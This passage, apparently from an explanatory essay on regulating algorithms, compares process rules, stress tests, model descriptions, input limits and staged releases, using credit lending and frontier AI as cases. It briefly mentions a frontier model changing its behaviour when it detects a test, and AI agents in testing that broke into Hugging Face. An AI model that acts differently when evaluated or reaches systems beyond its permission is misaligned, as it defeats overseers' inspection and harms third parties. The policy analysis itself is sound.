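The inspector in the example checks whether the trained model was a reasonable choice given the training data, not whether the lender has a risk management process. Gillis and colleagues use the term "evaluation obligations" for rules that require firms to assess and document risks without requiring a particular result, and they include the risk management article of the EU's AI Act among these.

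Suppose the lender sees bad signs, records them in a complete file, concludes that the risk is acceptable and launches the risky rule. If checking such files never changes the lender's choice, the regulator scores 2 minus the cost of checking, which is worse than having no regulatory rule.

The comparison is a little unfair to process rules because the lender in the example already understands its data perfectly. A real lender might notice a problem only because it had to write an assessment. A process rule can also require the lender to keep its training data and the version of the model it launched, which an inspector needs to judge the lender's choice after a bad result.

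A regulator can examine a lender's finished model before it refuses anyone, but nobody can examine a loan officer's judgement in full before she meets her first applicant. Gillis and colleagues think this is the main advantage that algorithms give regulators.

One way to use it is a stress test, in which the regulator runs the finished model on cases of its own choosing. Suppose the regulator keeps a file of 10,000 people who borrowed just before the last recession, with a record of who repaid. The lender's model would approve 6,000 of them and predicts that 8 per cent of those 6,000 would default, but 15 per cent did. If the lender earns $600 on a loan that is repaid and loses $4,000 on one that defaults, it would have expected to earn an average of $232 a loan and would instead have lost $90. This test would catch the model trained only on years when jobs were plentiful, which neither a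 ban on using race as an input nor a comparison of approval rates could do.

The regulator could run every lender's model on the same file, so that any differences in the results came from the models and not from who applied. If the file recorded race, lenders would not have to collect or guess applicants' race. The regulator would need to keep the file secret, or lenders would adjust their models to pass.

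A stress test's usefulness depends on its scenario. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Willen, 2018) points out that the US regulator of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac was testing them against an adverse economic scenario before the financial crisis. The government still had to take control of both companies in 2008.

When a model is too complicated to read, a regulator can also ask for a simplified description of it, such as the weights on a few important variables. The description has to distinguish between the models that the regulator cares about. In the example, a description that only separates the imprecise rule from the other two would be useless, because the dispute is between the risky and conservative rules.

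*Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) tested this idea on credit bureau records. It simulated a lender that trained a complex model on more than 500 variables for over 200,000 borrowers, and a regulator that could see only a short description of the model. Without regulation, the lender was 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants than minority applicants. When the regulator controlled the variables that best summarised the model overall, the gap fell to 0.9 points. When it controlled those most closely related to differences between groups, the gap almost disappeared and the forecasts remained good. Forcing the lender to use a simple model that anyone could read narrowed the gap by only 1.0 point and made the forecasts considerably worse.

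### How well the assumptions fit

The regulator in the example can read the model. This is roughly true in credit, given stress tests and well-chosen descriptions. A frontier model is much harder to read, because even an inspector who has all its weights cannot tell from them what it will do. The inspector has to run the model and watch its behaviour, which may change if the model detects the test.

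In the model, the regulator also knows every possible result and its probability. Lenders and their regulators have records of past recessions, and the main bad results in credit, such as defaults and unequal approvals, are familiar. Frontier AI developers have no such list of bad results. OpenAI's staff, for example, missed the significance of their agents' message board.

The cheapest regime works only if the regulator can act after something goes wrong. Evidence of bad loans arrives late, but the lender can usually still pay a fine or change its model. At the frontier, this assumption holds for limited failures. METR's visit to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack was in effect a voluntary inspection triggered by a bad result. The assumption does not hold for a catastrophe that the company could not pay for and nobody could undo.

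The last assumption is that a single number can represent what the regulator wants. This could be nearly true for a banking supervisor who cares about losses. A regulator who also cares about access to credit, gaps between groups and privacy would have to decide how much of one to give up for another, and people disagree about that. Gillis and colleagues acknowledge that their framework leaves out privacy and other ethical concerns.

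The choice of scores can also change which rule is best. In the example, the regulator scores −1 when the risky rule meets a weak economy. If that score were −7, the risky rule would average only ⅔ × 5 + ⅓ × (−7) = 1 even after good signs, so the regulator would always prefer the conservative rule. It could then ban the risky rule outright and score 2 without inspecting anything. The same is true for any score below −4. In credit, the regulator can estimate the cost of a bad year of loans well enough to know whether the score is above or below such a threshold, but for a frontier model the estimate depends on the chance and size of a disaster that has never happened.

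### When simple limits are best

Gillis and colleagues see two main reasons to limit a model's inputs before training. Later checks may be very difficult, perhaps because the regulator cannot get the data, or the regulator may object to the input itself, as when it wants a firm to set prices using only certain variables. If later checks are easy, they can do everything an input limit does, and more. Privacy is a separate justification.

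Gillis and colleagues also draw on Blattner and colleagues to explain when a regulator should allow only simple models. This restriction makes sense if simple models are nearly as good as complex ones, if the firm's aims are very different from the regulator's, or if the regulator cannot see the training data and has little idea what to expect. Gillis and colleagues observe that fears of AI as a threat to humanity often rest on some mixture of these conditions. Someone who holds those fears can therefore accept their framework and still support blunt limits.

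*Algorithm Design* (2021), by Annie Liang and colleagues, offers another defence of input limits. In their model, a regulator who cares about fairness chooses the inputs, and a firm that cares only about accuracy chooses the algorithm. Gans (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, explains what this implies for variables such as test scores in college admissions. If the algorithm may also use group membership, removing the scores does harm, because they contain useful information about both groups. If it may not, a regulator concerned with fairness might reasonably remove them. US lenders may not use race, and that ban can strengthen the case for banning other variables.

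Gans would rather leave the algorithm alone and regulate how people use its forecasts. The lender would use all available information, including race, and could then apply a cut-off of 13 per cent to one group and 15 per cent to another. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, similarly conclude that regulators should require firms to disclose their algorithms but should not restrict how firms train them. This approach would avoid the errors that arise when a model cannot use race, but under current US law separate cut-offs by race would be disparate treatment. The inspection Gillis and colleagues propose does not need separate cut-offs.

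In the book's *Introduction*, Agrawal, Gans and colleagues summarise the dispute over timing as one between rules on inputs, which can limit what AI achieves, and rules on outputs, which can punish firms for bad luck.

### When the company and the regulator disagree about the risk

The lender and the regulator in the example want different things but agree on the probabilities. Frontier developers and their regulators often disagree about the probabilities too. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) studies a developer that is more optimistic than the regulator and whose real beliefs the regulator cannot observe.

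Suppose a system would earn its developer $50 million. The regulator thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of causing $1 billion of harm, and the developer thinks the chance is 1 per cent. Even if the law makes the developer pay for all the harm, the developer expects to pay only $10 million and releases the system, although the regulator expects $100 million of harm. The regulator could correct for this by taxing developers more if they think the risk is lower, but developers would then overstate the risk they expect.

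Guerreiro and colleagues recommend two steps instead. If the risk looks low, the regulator allows a full release. Otherwise it limits the release to a test group, and then uses the results to approve the system or withdraw it. In their model the best number of testers is

κ × (α × Λ × *N* / κ)^(1/(1 − α)), up to a maximum of κ.

Here *N* is the number of potential users, and κ is the number of testers at which the test is certain to reveal something useful. α, which lies between 0 and 1, is lower if even a small test is likely to be informative. Λ compares the expected value of that information with the expected net harm of running the test. With a million potential users, κ of 100,000, α of 0.5 and Λ of 0.1, the regulator would allow 25,000 testers, who would have a 50 per cent chance of producing useful information. An optimistic developer who puts Λ at 0.15 would choose about 56,000.

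Unlike the lighter penalty, this policy still works in their model when the law caps the developer's liability. The regulator does not need to know what the developer believes, because it controls the release directly. Anthropic voluntarily did something similar in April 2026, when it restricted the release of its Claude Mythos model to learn about the risks.

The recommendation has three weaknesses. Guerreiro and colleagues judge the outcome by the regulator's beliefs, so a regulator wrongly afraid of a harmless system would count as having done well by blocking it. A test group also helps only if the developer can withdraw the system afterwards, which it cannot do once it has published the weights. Finally, Guerreiro and colleagues assume that outside harm grows with the number of users, so in their model a system with no users harms nobody, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were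 still in testing and had no users.
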